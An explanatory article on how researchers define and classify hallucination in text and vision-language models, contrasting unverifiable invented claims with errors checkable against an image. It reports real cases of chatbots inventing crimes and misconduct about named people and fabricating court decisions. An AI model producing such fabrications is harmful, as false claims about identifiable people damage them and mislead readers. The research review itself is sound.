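# Unverifiable fabrication in language models compared with verifiable errors about images

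## What is a hallucination, and what does it mean to verify a claim?

A large language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Much of their output is accurate, but some is false or unsupported by anything the model had to work from. Such output is usually called hallucination, and it reads as smoothly as the accurate text. Researchers have never settled on one definition, as Kim, Gal and colleagues note in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026). Some prefer "confabulation", a clinical term for false stories that fill gaps in memory without intent to deceive, or "bullshitting", meaning talk that is indifferent to the truth.

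In one invented example, a user asks a chatbot about a retired schoolteacher from a small town who has almost no online presence. The user attaches no documents, and web search is off. The chatbot repeats the town and profession from the question, then falsely adds that the teacher spent two years in the 1980s running a school in Kenya. In a second invented example, a user uploads a photograph of a path through a park and asks for a description. The model mentions the path, some trees, a woman with a dog, and a bench that isn't in the photograph.

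Both answers contain a false claim, where a claim is any statement that is either true or false. To judge a claim, someone has to compare it with a reference. For the bench, the reference is the photograph. For the years in Kenya, it could be the teacher's own memory, a school's staff records, or the text the model learned from, but the conversation supplies none of these. The choice of reference can change the verdict. For example, a summary that repeats a newspaper's mistake is correct if the reference is the newspaper, but wrong if the reference is the world. For this reason, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* that anyone who tests for hallucination should state which reference "world" the test assumes.

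Both examples are realistic. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. They also asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. None of the chatbots searched the web, and each gave a different wrong title.

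A much nastier case reached Norway's data protection authority. ChatGPT had falsely said that a Norwegian man, Arve Hjalmar Holmen, killed two of his sons and went to prison for 21 years, according to the BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*. The European privacy group noyb stressed in *AI hallucinations* that the output mixed this invention with real, identifiable details of his life. *Hallucination of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that included "some benches and a fence" in its description of a picture that contains neither.

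### Answering from parameters

A model's parameters are the numbers, usually billions of them, that determine which continuation it predicts. Developers set them in two broad stages. In the first, pretraining, they run the model over an enormous body of text. At each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and training then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual next token more probable. As Huang, Yu and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, the model learns grammar and a great deal of factual knowledge this way. But it still only completes text, so it may well respond to a question with more questions.

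Post-training turns a model that completes text into an assistant. Developers first train the model on instructions paired with good responses (supervised fine-tuning). They then use reinforcement learning or related methods to make it more likely to give responses that people prefer or that a program can mark as correct.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) is unusually open about the scale of its training. Pretraining its 32-billion-parameter model took about 47 days, including two shorter follow-up phases, and post-training took about 9. The initial pretraining run used 5.5 trillion tokens of text, or roughly 170 for every parameter, so the parameters can't be a word-for-word archive of the training text. Models tend to retain facts that recur often. Huang and colleagues identify rarely mentioned facts, which they call long-tail knowledge, as hard for models to memorize.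 A small-town schoolteacher's career is an extreme example.

When a model answers from its parameters, it generates a reply without looking anything up. It performs the same calculation whether the training text contained the relevant fact ten thousand times, once or never, and it returns no source with the answer. If the user asks where the story about Kenya comes from, the model generates a source the same way it generated the story.

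### How a picture gets into a language model

A vision-language model adds an image to the material that the language model works from. Most current ones have the same three parts, which *LRCP* (2026), a paper on making such models cheaper to run, sets out compactly. A vision encoder turns the image into features, lists of numbers that represent its patches. A projector, often a small network, converts the features into the format of the language model's own tokens. The language model then takes the image tokens and the text tokens together as one sequence and writes its answer a token at a time. With V for the image tokens, T for the question and yⱼ for the j-th token of the answer Y, the probability of a whole answer is

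p(Y | V, T) = ∏ⱼ p(yⱼ | V, T, y₁, …, yⱼ₋₁)

Removing V from the formula gives the text-only case, where the teacher's biography depends on the question, the words already written, and the model's parameters, which the formula leaves implicit. When V is included, the probability of the word "bench" can also depend on the photograph, but the formula doesn't guarantee that it depends on the photograph enough.

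Developers typically build such a system from an existing encoder and language model. As Bai and colleagues describe it, they hold both fixed and train only the part that connects them, using pairs of images and captions from the web. They then train on instructions about images, much as in ordinary post-training.

Some recent models drop the separate encoder and project raw patches straight into the language model. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) converts each block of 16 × 16 pixels into one of 131,072 codes and adds those codes to the language model's vocabulary, so an image of 512 × 512 pixels becomes 1,024 tokens. Some detail is lost because each code represents 256 pixels. The person checking the answer still has the original picture, which can be a perfectly good reference even where the model received a poor version of it.

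### Four meanings of "verifiable"

The literature uses "verifiable" in at least four senses. Whether the claim about the bench is verifiable and the claim about Kenya is not depends on which sense a writer means.

In the narrowest sense, a claim is verifiable if a reader can **check it from the input** given to the model. The photograph is enough to check the claim about the bench, but the claim in the teacher's case can't be checked this way because the only input was the question. *The Performance–Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization* (2026) applies this meaning to systems that retrieve documents before they answer. In these systems, a reader can use the documents to catch a claim that contradicts them (an "intrinsic" hallucination), while a claim the documents don't address (an "extrinsic" one) indicates only that the documents are insufficient.

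Some claims about images are also impossible to verify. If the description had added that the woman with the dog was waiting for her sister, the photograph would not show whether that was true. Mickus, Savelli and colleagues (2026) met this problem in *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* while labelling 20,000 answers to questions about images. They told their annotators to treat factual claims that the image cannot verify as hallucinations, a decision that other researchers might dispute.

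The claim about the years in Kenya may be **checkable from an outside record**. A staff register might list where the teacher worked in 1984, or someone might be able to phone the teacher and ask. How much a search can prove depends on how complete the record is. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a case that Biswas and Lin recall in *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), lawyers submitted court decisions that an AI system had made up, and a federal court sanctioned them. Courts keep systematic records of their decisions, so if a thorough search fails to find one, that is strong evidence that it doesn't exist. Nobody keeps a comparable record of what schoolteachers did in the 1980s, so finding nothing about Kenya barely changes how likely the claim is.

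Huang and colleagues define "factual fabrication" in this sense, as output that cannot be verified against established knowledge of the world. Their example is a model's claim that the construction of the Eiffel Tower drove the "Parisian tiger" to extinction. But this seems closer to the example of the court decisions than to that of the schoolteacher. If tigers had lived around Paris in 1889, zoologists would know, so the lack of any record of them is strong evidence against the claim.

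How easily a claim can be verified also depends on who has the record. Holmen could refute the story about himself at once, but a stranger who read the same output would have needed court files or old news reports to check it. Holmen said he was most scared that somebody might read it and believe it.

People who build benchmarks usually call a claim verifiable if an evaluator with time, training and tools can check it. Mickus and colleagues had three annotators judge each answer and mark the exact words that were wrong. The annotators had practice items and a briefing, and each worked through about 1,250 items in a month. The evaluator can also be a program. In reinforcement learning, developers call rewards "verifiable" when software can score the output, for instance by comparing the answer to a mathematics problem with a known solution. A claim that is verifiable in this sense may still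 be far too much work for anyone to check in the middle of a conversation.

*Steering the Verifiability of Multimodal AI Hallucinations* (Pang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) measures a different kind of verifiability, whether ordinary people notice the error. Experts first confirmed which descriptions contained a word that did not fit the image, so every error was already verifiable for an evaluator. Forty volunteers then had 15 seconds per item to find the wrong word, with the photograph on screen the whole time. For one picture of a boat, everyone caught the false claim that the sky was cloudless. Only 20% caught the false claim that the boat was made of wood, and the median response to that item took 2.3 seconds. This kind of verifiability depends partly on the reader and the time allowed, so a longer time limit or higher stakes would presumably change the numbers.

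Outside the laboratory, users choose whether to check a model's claims. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), an interview-style study of users, 38% of participants said they always verify what a model gives them, 51% said they do so selectively, and 11% said they never do. These figures are self-reported, so the 38% is probably too high. People also differ in what they count as verifying. Among the student comments in *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) that described some form of verification, 30% described going back to the same model, for example by repeating the question or asking how confident it was. A changed answer is a useful warning, but the model is not an independent source, so a matching answer may only repeat the fabrication.

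"Verifiable" can also describe the form of a sentence, with no checking involved, and this use is easy to confuse with the others. *VERISCORE* (2024), a method for scoring the factual accuracy of long answers, extracts only "verifiable" claims, meaning descriptions of a single event or state with enough detail to identify it, and ignores advice, fiction and opinion. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) prompts a model to judge from a claim's wording alone whether it is verifiable. "The teacher ran a school in Kenya from 1983 to 1985" would easily count as verifiable in this sense because it is specific and objective, even though there may be nobody alive who could confirm or refute it.

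### A contrast still to be tested

The two examples suggest that text answers often come with nothing to check them against, while a description of an image comes with the image. There is decent evidence for the claim about text. Biswas and Lin examined 368,644 exchanges from real chatbot conversations in which the user replied to a checkable claim or recommendation. Of the chatbot answers, 31.9% invoked research, experts or some other outside authority, but only 1.33% contained a web address. In 28.7% of the exchanges, the user's next message asked for support or disputed the answer. The saved conversations may omit sources that users saw on screen, and they don't show whether users checked answers elsewhere, so the figures understate both the evidence provided and the amount of checking.

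Having a reference in view may also help the model, as well as the checker. *HalluWorld* (2026), a benchmark that places models in artificial environments whose true state is fully known, found that the strongest models make almost no mistakes about what they can directly observe, but still make errors about what they observed earlier and what will happen next. These environments are much tidier than photographs, however, so it's unclear how far the result carries over.

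The contrast may also depend less on whether the material is text or an image than on whether the user has supplied something to check the answer against. If a user pastes in an article and asks for a summary, the summary can be checked against the article, even though both are text. A photograph of a bridge, however, probably won't settle the question of who built it. It remains to be tested whether claims about images are easier to verify, in which of the four senses, and for whom.

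## How do the surveys define and classify hallucination?

Computer scientists first used "hallucination" for something useful. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) traces the term to a 2000 paper called *Hallucinating Faces*. Programs of this kind were meant to sharpen low-resolution pictures by inventing plausible detail. The word became a criticism when researchers applied it to programs that translate or summarize, which should stick to the text they are given.

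In translation, the reference is the original sentence. Most researchers use the word "hallucination" only for translations that have lost all connection to that sentence, so an ordinary mistranslation doesn't count. Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, discuss two kinds. A "detached" hallucination reads well but is unrelated to the original. For example, a German sentence about the need for stricter checks was translated as a claim that "blood alone moves the wheel of history". An "oscillatory" hallucination repeats itself, as when a sentence about a year's production of pizzas became a passage that kept returning to the United States. According to *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (2023), such failures are much rarer in translation than in summarization or question answering, possibly because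 translation allows less freedom in what to write.

Anyone who reads both languages can spot a detached translation immediately. But people who need a translation usually can't read the original, so they can't check the translation against it even when they have both.

### Summaries and the article behind them

The definition became much broader in research on summarization. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) count a summary as hallucinated if any stretch of words in it lacks support in the article. They call a hallucination intrinsic if it misrepresents terms or concepts from the article, and extrinsic if it adds material that the article doesn't contain.

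To see how common each kind of hallucination was, three annotators compared 2,500 one-sentence summaries with the BBC articles behind them. Four automatic systems had written 2,000 of the summaries, and journalists had written the other 500. All three annotators marked the same kind of hallucination on at least one word in 73% to 79% of each system's summaries and in 77% of the journalists' summaries.

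In this collection, the journalist's "summary" is the sentence that introduced the news story, and it often includes true details that the rest of the article doesn't repeat. The systems had learned from such sentences. The two groups did differ in intrinsic hallucinations, which appeared in 17% to 20% of the systems' summaries but only 7% of the journalists'.

Professional journalists have a hallucination rate of 77% under this definition, which shows that the definition has little to do with truth. Maynez and colleagues therefore ran a second test, in which annotators could consult Wikipedia and Google to judge whether the systems' hallucinated summaries were true. Over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were wrong. That figure may be slightly high because a summary counted as true only if all three annotators agreed. The systems were also far weaker than current ones.

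Some additions were correct, though. One system dated the London mayoral election to 2016, a year the article never mentions. Maynez and colleagues consider such additions acceptable if they are true and improve the summary.

### Intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination

Ji and colleagues extended the two terms to most kinds of text generation. They define hallucination as output that is nonsensical or unfaithful to the source. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source. In their example, an article reports that the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, and the summary gives the year as 2021. An extrinsic hallucination is a claim that the source neither supports nor contradicts. In their example, a summary states that China has begun clinical trials of a COVID-19 vaccine, but the article mentions trials without mentioning China.

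The surveys stress that an extrinsic hallucination may be true, and can even help by supplying background that the source leaves out. Most researchers still treat such additions with caution, since a reader can't tell from the source which ones are true.

Ji and colleagues present these categories as following earlier work, including that of Maynez and colleagues, but they use a different test. Maynez and colleagues ask where the material came from, whereas Ji and colleagues ask whether the source contradicts the claim. The two tests can give opposite answers. One system in the BBC study renamed the politician Zac Goldsmith "Nigel". Maynez and colleagues call this extrinsic because "Nigel" isn't in the article, but it is intrinsic by the later definition because the article gives a different first name. Another system called Sadiq Khan a former mayor of London. Maynez and colleagues label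 that intrinsic because it recombines material from the article, but they also observe that the article doesn't confirm it. By the later definition, a claim is extrinsic if the source neither confirms nor contradicts it.

The source also varies by task. For a program that turns a table of basketball results into prose, the source is the table, so if the table gives the Houston Rockets 18 wins and 5 losses, a report of "18-4" is an intrinsic hallucination. In a conversation, the source can be the earlier turns or a passage of background knowledge supplied with them. In question answering, Ji and colleagues found no standard definition, but noted that researchers mostly took world knowledge as the source.

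That last case broadens the idea a great deal. Anyone can check whether a claim appears in an article or table given to the model, but world knowledge has no clear boundary, and nobody can search all of it.

Ji and colleagues use "faithfulness" for agreement with the source and "factuality" for agreement with the world. Some earlier researchers judged factuality against the source too, which makes the two words synonyms. If a model reproduces somebody's real email address from its training text, Ji and colleagues count this as a hallucination, because the address wasn't in the input. By that standard, a chatbot that correctly answers a question from memory is also adding something its input doesn't contain.

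### When there is no document

This standard doesn't suit chatbots, because people often ask them for facts without supplying a document. Huang and colleagues therefore made factuality and faithfulness the two main branches of their classification.

A factuality hallucination conflicts with real-world facts or can't be verified against them. The first type, factual contradiction, is a claim that known facts refute. An "entity error" names the wrong person or thing, as in the claim that Thomas Edison invented the telephone. A "relation error" gets the connection between two things wrong, as in the claim that Edison invented the light bulb, which he only improved. The second type, factual fabrication, is divided into "unverifiability" and "overclaim". The claim about the Parisian tiger is the example of unverifiability. The same answer about the Eiffel Tower also contains the overclaim that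 the tower is widely recognized as the origin of the global green architecture movement.

Whether an answer is a faithfulness hallucination depends on what is in the conversation. Instruction inconsistency is a failure to do what the user asked, such as answering a question instead of translating it into Spanish. Context inconsistency is a conflict with the supplied text, as when the text puts the source of the Nile in the Great Lakes region and the summary moves it to the mountains. Logical inconsistency is a conflict within the answer, as when a model correctly reaches 2x = 8, divides both sides by 2, and concludes that x = 3.

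The fabrication category matters most for a claim like the schoolteacher's years in Kenya, and it is the least clearly defined. Huang and colleagues describe unverifiability hallucinations as statements that are either "entirely non-existent" or impossible to verify from available sources. These are different problems, and the tiger example illustrates only the first, since zoological records are good enough to rule it out. Someone could also check the overclaim example by reading histories of architecture to see whether they credit the Eiffel Tower. Neither example is a claim that would remain unresolved after a competent search. The Kenya story might be, but it would get the same label as the tiger.

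*Siren's Song in the AI Ocean* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) classifies hallucinations by what the output conflicts with. An input-conflicting hallucination departs from what the user supplied. For example, a summary of a story about a friend called Hill calls him Lucas. A context-conflicting hallucination departs from the model's own earlier output. In one example, an answer about the commissioner of the National Basketball Association first names Adam Silver, then his predecessor, Stern. A fact-conflicting hallucination departs from world knowledge. When asked for the mother of King Afonso II of Portugal, a model named Urraca of Castile instead of Dulce of Barcelona.

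The word "conflicting" doesn't quite fit two of the categories, because they also include claims that conflict with nothing. A revised version of the survey describes a test in which the researchers gave the model Llama 3.1 several paragraphs about Steve Jobs and asked which temple his mentor returned to in Japan. The model named one, though the paragraphs didn't. Zhang and colleagues call this "clear" input-conflicting hallucination, but Ji and colleagues would call it extrinsic. Zhang and colleagues also put all unverifiable content under fact-conflicting hallucination, and they acknowledge that they chose this to have a workable standard. Others object that some unverifiable content, such as an idea for a research paper, shouldn't count as hallucination.

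The surveys exclude some other faults from hallucination. They classify the reply "Sorry, I don't know" as under-informative when the model should be able to answer the question, and they count a stereotyped description of a schoolteacher as bias. They also note that fact-conflicting hallucination is difficult to judge because no single authoritative source covers every question, so judging it includes choosing a reference.

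Many researchers stopped counting true additions as hallucinations. Yang, Sun and Wan (2023) report in *A New Benchmark and Reverse Validation Method for Passage-level Hallucination Detection* that recent work on large language models used "hallucination" only for false statements and invented, unverifiable knowledge. They explain that correct background knowledge from the model's memory makes an answer more informative. A chatbot that couldn't draw on its memory would be of little use when the user supplies no document.

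Their own labelling procedure shows how unverifiable claims can end up classed as non-factual after this change. They had ChatGPT write short encyclopedia articles about 300 subjects, and annotators checked each article against Wikipedia. If Wikipedia didn't settle a claim, the annotators marked the article "unverifiable". They then searched the web and relabelled every such article as either factual or non-factual, using a definition of "non-factual" that included unverifiable information.

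Articles were non-factual for 14% of the subjects with the most Google results, compared with 40% of those with the fewest. Yang and colleagues take this as evidence that models hallucinate where they lack knowledge. That is probably right, but annotators would also have had less material for checking claims about obscure subjects, so some of the difference could come from true claims they couldn't confirm.

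### The image as the fact

Surveys of vision-language models define hallucination by comparing the model's text with a reference the user supplies, the image. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a contradiction between the text and the visual input, which is "taken as 'fact'". The survey separates errors of judgement from errors of description. A model makes an error of judgement if it is shown three birds and answers "Yes" when asked whether there is a cat. Errors of description are mistakes the model makes when it describes the picture in its own words.

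The surveys also sort errors by what the model gets wrong about the picture. An object error adds something that isn't there, such as a laptop or a small dog. An attribute error misdescribes something that is there, such as saying a man has long hair when he doesn't. A relation error misstates how things in the picture are arranged, such as saying a bicycle is in front of a man when it is somewhere else.

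Bai and colleagues use almost the same three types, though they call the first "category". Their example of an attribute error is "pink blossoms", where the color is wrong. Their example of a relation error is people "standing around her, watching", when the people are in the picture but not doing that. They note that a description can also fail by leaving objects out. Research on object hallucination mostly ignores this failure, partly because human judges care more about whether a description is correct than how much it covers.

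The types used by Liu, Xue and colleagues and by Bai and colleagues have no separate category for claims that the picture can't settle. Ji and colleagues had included one in 2022, when research on hallucination about images had barely begun. In their classification, a caption that adds a mirror on top of a photographed chest of drawers is an intrinsic object hallucination, because the photograph shows that there isn't one. A caption that mentions letters inside the drawers is an extrinsic object hallucination, because the photograph can't show whether they are there.

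This partly explains why errors about images seem so verifiable. If hallucination means a contradiction with the image, then anyone who looks carefully enough can check every hallucination against the image. Text-only surveys included unverifiable claims in their definitions. Some of the contrast between the two fields therefore comes from these definitions rather than from measurements of models. A definition for images can also include unverifiable claims, as the one used by Mickus and colleagues does.

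Bai and colleagues doubt that findings about text-only models carry over to vision-language models. They argue that research on text studies conflicts with facts, instructions and context, while research on images mainly studies mismatches between the text and the picture. This difference is a fair reason not to compare numbers across the two fields. But it is a weak reason to expect the models to behave differently, because it describes what researchers chose to study. A summary that contradicts its article and a caption that contradicts its photograph are both failures of faithfulness, and the definitions do not rule out a common cause.

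Chen, Min and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection*, take the opposite approach and apply the division between faithfulness and factuality to images. Their faithfulness errors concern objects, attributes or the whole scene, which includes relations between objects. They treat a wrong number of objects as an object error, whereas Bai and colleagues put counting under attributes. Chen and colleagues also cover programs that generate pictures from text. They judge these pictures against the user's prompt, so a triangular clock is an error if the prompt asked for an oval one.

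Their factuality errors matter more for verifiability. In one example, a model identifies a picture of the Louvre as the Egyptian pyramids. In another, it describes an X-ray of lungs affected by COVID-19 as showing healthy lungs. Both images contain evidence of the error, but a viewer needs outside knowledge to recognize it. Most adults know enough to correct the first mistake, but few know enough to correct the second.

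### What later surveys add

The surveys of 2025 didn't settle the terminology and in some ways loosened it. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) keeps the intrinsic and extrinsic types but illustrates them with a question that comes without a document. A user asks who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*. "Charles Dickens" is an intrinsic hallucination because it contradicts the "ground truth", meaning the answer the evaluator already holds. An answer that correctly names Jane Austen but adds that she completed the manuscript in 1797 is extrinsic because the ground truth doesn't mention the manuscript, even though the addition may well be true. The same response might contain no hallucination if the evaluator had written a longer answer key.

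They also adopt the types of Huang and colleagues, and they repeat the problem with the Parisian tiger example. They illustrate unverifiable fabrication with the claim that one Sarah Collins travelled to Mars, but they reject the claim because nobody has been to Mars, which refutes it rather than showing that it can't be verified. Their example of context inconsistency has a similar problem. A passage states that Leonardo da Vinci painted the *Mona Lisa*, and the model dates the painting to the 17th century. The date is wrong, but recognizing the error requires outside knowledge of when Leonardo lived.

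Their added distinction between hallucination and creativity is more useful. A user who asks for a story needs the model to invent things. The sentence about Sarah Collins would be fine in a science-fiction story, so whether it is a hallucination depends on the request as well as the facts.

In *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, Cossio (2025) gives "extrinsic" another meaning. An extrinsic hallucination must be inconsistent with the training data, and the input must neither support nor refute it. The first condition resembles the definition in the benchmark HalluLens, which criticizes older taxonomies for mixing up hallucination and factuality. This condition compares the output with the training data, which users can almost never read, instead of with a source they can read. Cossio classifies the Parisian tiger example as extrinsic.

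Cossio also lists many narrower types, which follow several different principles. "Temporal disorientation" groups errors by subject, such as the claim that Haruki Murakami won the Nobel Prize in Literature in 2016. "Ethical violations" groups them by the harm they do, as when a chatbot falsely accused a professor of sexual misconduct and cited an article that didn't exist. Cossio classifies the slip from Silver to Stern, which Zhang and colleagues call context-conflicting, as a "nonsensical response". These labels may help someone looking for a particular kind of damage, but several can easily apply to a single false sentence.

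There is a mathematical definition too, which Cossio recounts from the paper *Hallucination is Inevitable*. Let S be the set of all possible inputs, f a function that gives the one correct output for every input, and h[i] the model after its i-th stage of training. The model hallucinates with respect to f if

∀ i ∈ ℕ, ∃ s ∈ S such that h[i](s) ≠ f(s)

At every stage of training, the model gets at least one input wrong. The proof of inevitability lists the model's stages one after another and constructs an f that disagrees with each of them somewhere. Every computable model therefore hallucinates with respect to some f, but the theorem doesn't give how often, and one wrong answer at each stage is enough. The reference here, f, is perfect and would contain the truth about the teacher and Kenya, so every claim could in principle be verified, but nobody can consult it.

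In 2026, Kim and colleagues proposed classifying errors by how stable they are when a question is reworded. They found that only 35% of recent papers on hallucination define it as a confident wrong answer, and they argue that everyone should. They propose asking the same question in about ten wordings. If at least one wording produces the right answer, the error is a "semantic illusion", and if none does, it is a "confabulation". This separates a model that can reach the right answer from one that apparently can't, which the older surveys don't attempt. But the evaluator must already know the right answer, so the test can't classify a claim that nobody can check.

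### Four outputs, many labels

The table applies every scheme to the same outputs to make the disagreements easier to see. The first output is the wrong year for the Ebola vaccine. The second is the correct year, 2016, in the summary of an article that doesn't give it. The third is the claim about the Parisian tiger, made without any source document, and the fourth is the caption about letters inside the drawers. Where a survey doesn't discuss an output, the label follows from the survey's wording or its closest example. A dash marks a kind of task that the scheme doesn't cover.

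| Scheme | Ebola vaccine dated 2021, article gives 2019 | True year "2016", absent from the article | Parisian tiger, no document | Letters in the drawers, photograph can't show them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maynez and colleagues | Extrinsic, as "2021" isn't in the article | Extrinsic but acceptable | – | – |
| Ji and colleagues | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | No standard label | Extrinsic object hallucination |
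| Zhang and colleagues | Input-conflicting | Input-conflicting | Fact-conflicting | – |
| Huang and colleagues | Context inconsistency | Context inconsistency, if additions count | Factual fabrication | – |
| Yang and colleagues | Hallucination | Not a hallucination | Hallucination | – |
| Liu, Xue and colleagues | – | – | – | No label, as nothing contradicts it |
| Bai and colleagues | – | – | – | Category error, if it counts |
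| Alansari and Luqman | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Factual fabrication | – |
| Cossio | Intrinsic | Contextual inconsistency | Extrinsic | Category error, if it counts |

Every text scheme counts the wrong year as a hallucination, though under different names. The schemes disagree about the true year and the letters, which the reference doesn't mention. Some count such claims as hallucinations, some don't, and some leave it unclear. Two teams could therefore run the same model on the same articles and publish very different hallucination rates without either making a mistake. Cossio similarly complains that inconsistent definitions make it hard to compare studies.

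Even a single agreed scheme would leave out the person reading the answer. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), which proposes a measure of how reliable people think a model is, points out that these taxonomies define each category by how the output relates to a reference. A cautiously worded invention that the user notices and ignores gets the same label as a confident one that the user acts on. The label "extrinsic" means that the source can't settle the claim, but it doesn't show whether the user could check it another way, such as with a phone call.

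## Does a claim that cannot be checked count as a hallucination?

Suppose the school's records are lost, the retired teacher has died, and nobody remembers whether the years in Kenya happened. Whether the chatbot hallucinated then depends on the definition of hallucination. Some researchers include any claim that nobody can verify. Others compare the claim with the model's training text, and still others include only claims that a stated reference shows to be false.

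### Counting whatever nobody can verify

Huang and colleagues take the broadest view, since their category of factual fabrication would include the Kenya story even if it were true. This view is still common. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of large AI models, defines hallucination as unfaithful information that is "not fully grounded or verifiable".

The main argument for counting unsupported claims as hallucinations is that it protects readers, who can't tell a lucky guess from knowledge. It also spares annotators from having to prove that a claim is false. Mickus and colleagues applied a version of this view to images. Their annotators marked a hallucination when an answer placed a generic tropical beach in Thailand, because the claim was more specific than the picture justified, but they accepted an answer that placed a street in Paris when the Eiffel Tower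 was visible in the background.

The drawback is that the verdict depends on the checker. An annotator with access to a good archive might confirm a claim that another annotator gave up on, so a model's hallucination rate could fall without any change in its output. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) instead includes instructions for an AI auditor to count only details that contradict the reference answer or are specific and demonstrably false, and not those that are just missing from it. If the reference answer gave only the teacher's town and profession, this auditor would probably not count the Kenya story as a hallucination.

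### Comparing the claim with the training data

In *HalluLens*, a benchmark for text-only models, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) argue that Huang and colleagues confuse hallucination with failures of factuality. Bang and colleagues call output a hallucination only if it is inconsistent with what the model had access to, either in training or in the conversation. They treat disagreement with the world as a separate failure of factuality. An intrinsic hallucination is inconsistent with the input, while an extrinsic one, as in Cossio's scheme, is inconsistent with the training data.

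Bang and colleagues use examples about the Olympics to distinguish hallucinations from failures of factuality. A user asks a model whose training data ends in September 2023 about the latest Summer Olympics, and it answers Tokyo, in 2021. By late 2024 that is wrong, because Paris has hosted the Games since, but it matches the training data, so they call it a failure of factuality and not a hallucination. If the model answers Cape Town, which has never hosted the Games, that is an extrinsic hallucination. In another example, the user supplies a document that places the 2024 Games on Mars and asks where they took place according to the document. If the model answers Paris, the answer is true, but it is an intrinsic hallucination because it contradicts the document.

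Another example is a request for information about Storyhouse, a nonexistent bookshop in Hong Kong. The training data should contain nothing about it, so a model that describes its unique collection of novels is hallucinating.

By the same reasoning, the Kenya story is a hallucination if the training data contains nothing about the teacher's career, even if the teacher did go to Kenya. It isn't one if the model learned it from a mistaken blog post, because Bang and colleagues excuse any claim that some part of the training data supports. Huang and colleagues trace a common misconception, that Edison invented the light bulb, to training text that repeats the mistake. Bang and colleagues would therefore have a reason not to count it as a hallucination.

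They separate the two problems partly because the remedies differ. A model that learns to decline when it is uncertain will stop describing Storyhouse, but it will still lack information about the Paris Games, which up-to-date documents would supply. This is a good reason to score the two separately.

Bang and colleagues also argue that judging factuality requires an outside authority, which can be hard to agree on, while hallucination is judged against a reference internal to the model. That may be true in principle, but outsiders can seldom inspect the training data, so it is usually harder for them to check a claim against that data than against the world.

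Bang and colleagues themselves have to use substitutes for the training data, which they assume includes Wikipedia and excludes names they have made up. These assumptions are sensible, but they mean that the tests partly apply the other definitions. Long answers are checked only against Wikipedia, so a true claim that a model learned from a newspaper can count against the model. When they check short answers, they count "unverifiable" ones as hallucinations, which is close to Huang and colleagues' rule.

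A few developers, including the makers of Olmo 3, publish their training data, so an outsider could search it for the teacher's name. But even a complete search would leave the definition unclear. The product of two eight-digit numbers probably appears nowhere in the training data, yet nobody would call the correct product a hallucination. "Consistent with the training data" must therefore include at least some of what follows from the data, and it's hard to say how much.

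### Judging the claim against a reference world

Liu and colleagues, who want every test to state its reference, turned that advice into a formal definition in December 2025 and revised the paper in June 2026. The definition starts with a reference world, W, which settles what counts as true:

W = (S, H, R)

S is the set of possible states of the world. H is the set of possible interaction histories, which include instructions and earlier messages. R is a set of rules for which combinations of state and history are allowed. If the task is to summarize a news article, S contains the facts in the article, H contains the request for a summary, and R can specify that the article is complete and authoritative.

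The view, V(W, x), picks out the part of W that is relevant to an input x and available to the model. In the summary task, the model can see the whole article. When a user asks a factual question without supplying a document, the view is empty. In one example, a user asks who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature and the model names Haruki Murakami. This answer is false because it contradicts the prize records in W, even though the model could not consult them.

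The conflict policy, P, determines which source takes precedence when two disagree. In the example about Mars, "Paris" is wrong if the supplied document overrides everything else, and right if the real world does.

Finally, the evaluator splits the model's output y into a set of atomic claims, C(y), which are short statements that can each be judged separately. A truth function gives each claim c one of three values:

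T(x, c) ∈ {true, false, unknown}

T depends on both W and P. The output hallucinates with respect to them if and only if

∃ c ∈ C(y) such that T(x, c) = false

A single false claim is enough to make the whole output a hallucination, but no number of unknown claims is.

Liu and colleagues illustrate the third value with Freedonia, the fictional country in the Marx Brothers film *Duck Soup*. A user states that Freedonia lies on the east coast, above New York, and asks for its capital. The system retrieves a document describing the country as fictional, with no real capital. The model replies that the capital is Freedstadt, that it lies on the eastern coast, and that Freedonia has two million people. Under the policy in this example, retrieved documents override the model's memory. Liu and colleagues mark the claims about the capital and its location as false, so the answer counts as a hallucination.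 They mark the population claim as unknown because the retrieved document doesn't give a population.

So if the model had given only the population, its answer would not have been a hallucination. That seems odd, since the model invented all three details in the same way. The label also depends on the evaluator's rules. Liu and colleagues judge the capital by the real world, where Freedonia has none, but the population by the world of the film. A rule that fictional countries have no inhabitants would make the population claim false too.

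### The photograph and the biography

For the photograph of the park, W can be the picture itself. The picture shows no bench, so the claim that it contains one is false. A bench just outside the frame would not make the claim true, because the user asked for a description of the photograph. The model receives the picture, minus any detail that the vision encoder loses, so the view is nearly as complete as W.

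For the biography, W is whatever the evaluator can establish about the teacher, which may be little more than a town and a profession. The view contains only the user's question. The claim about Kenya is classified as unknown.

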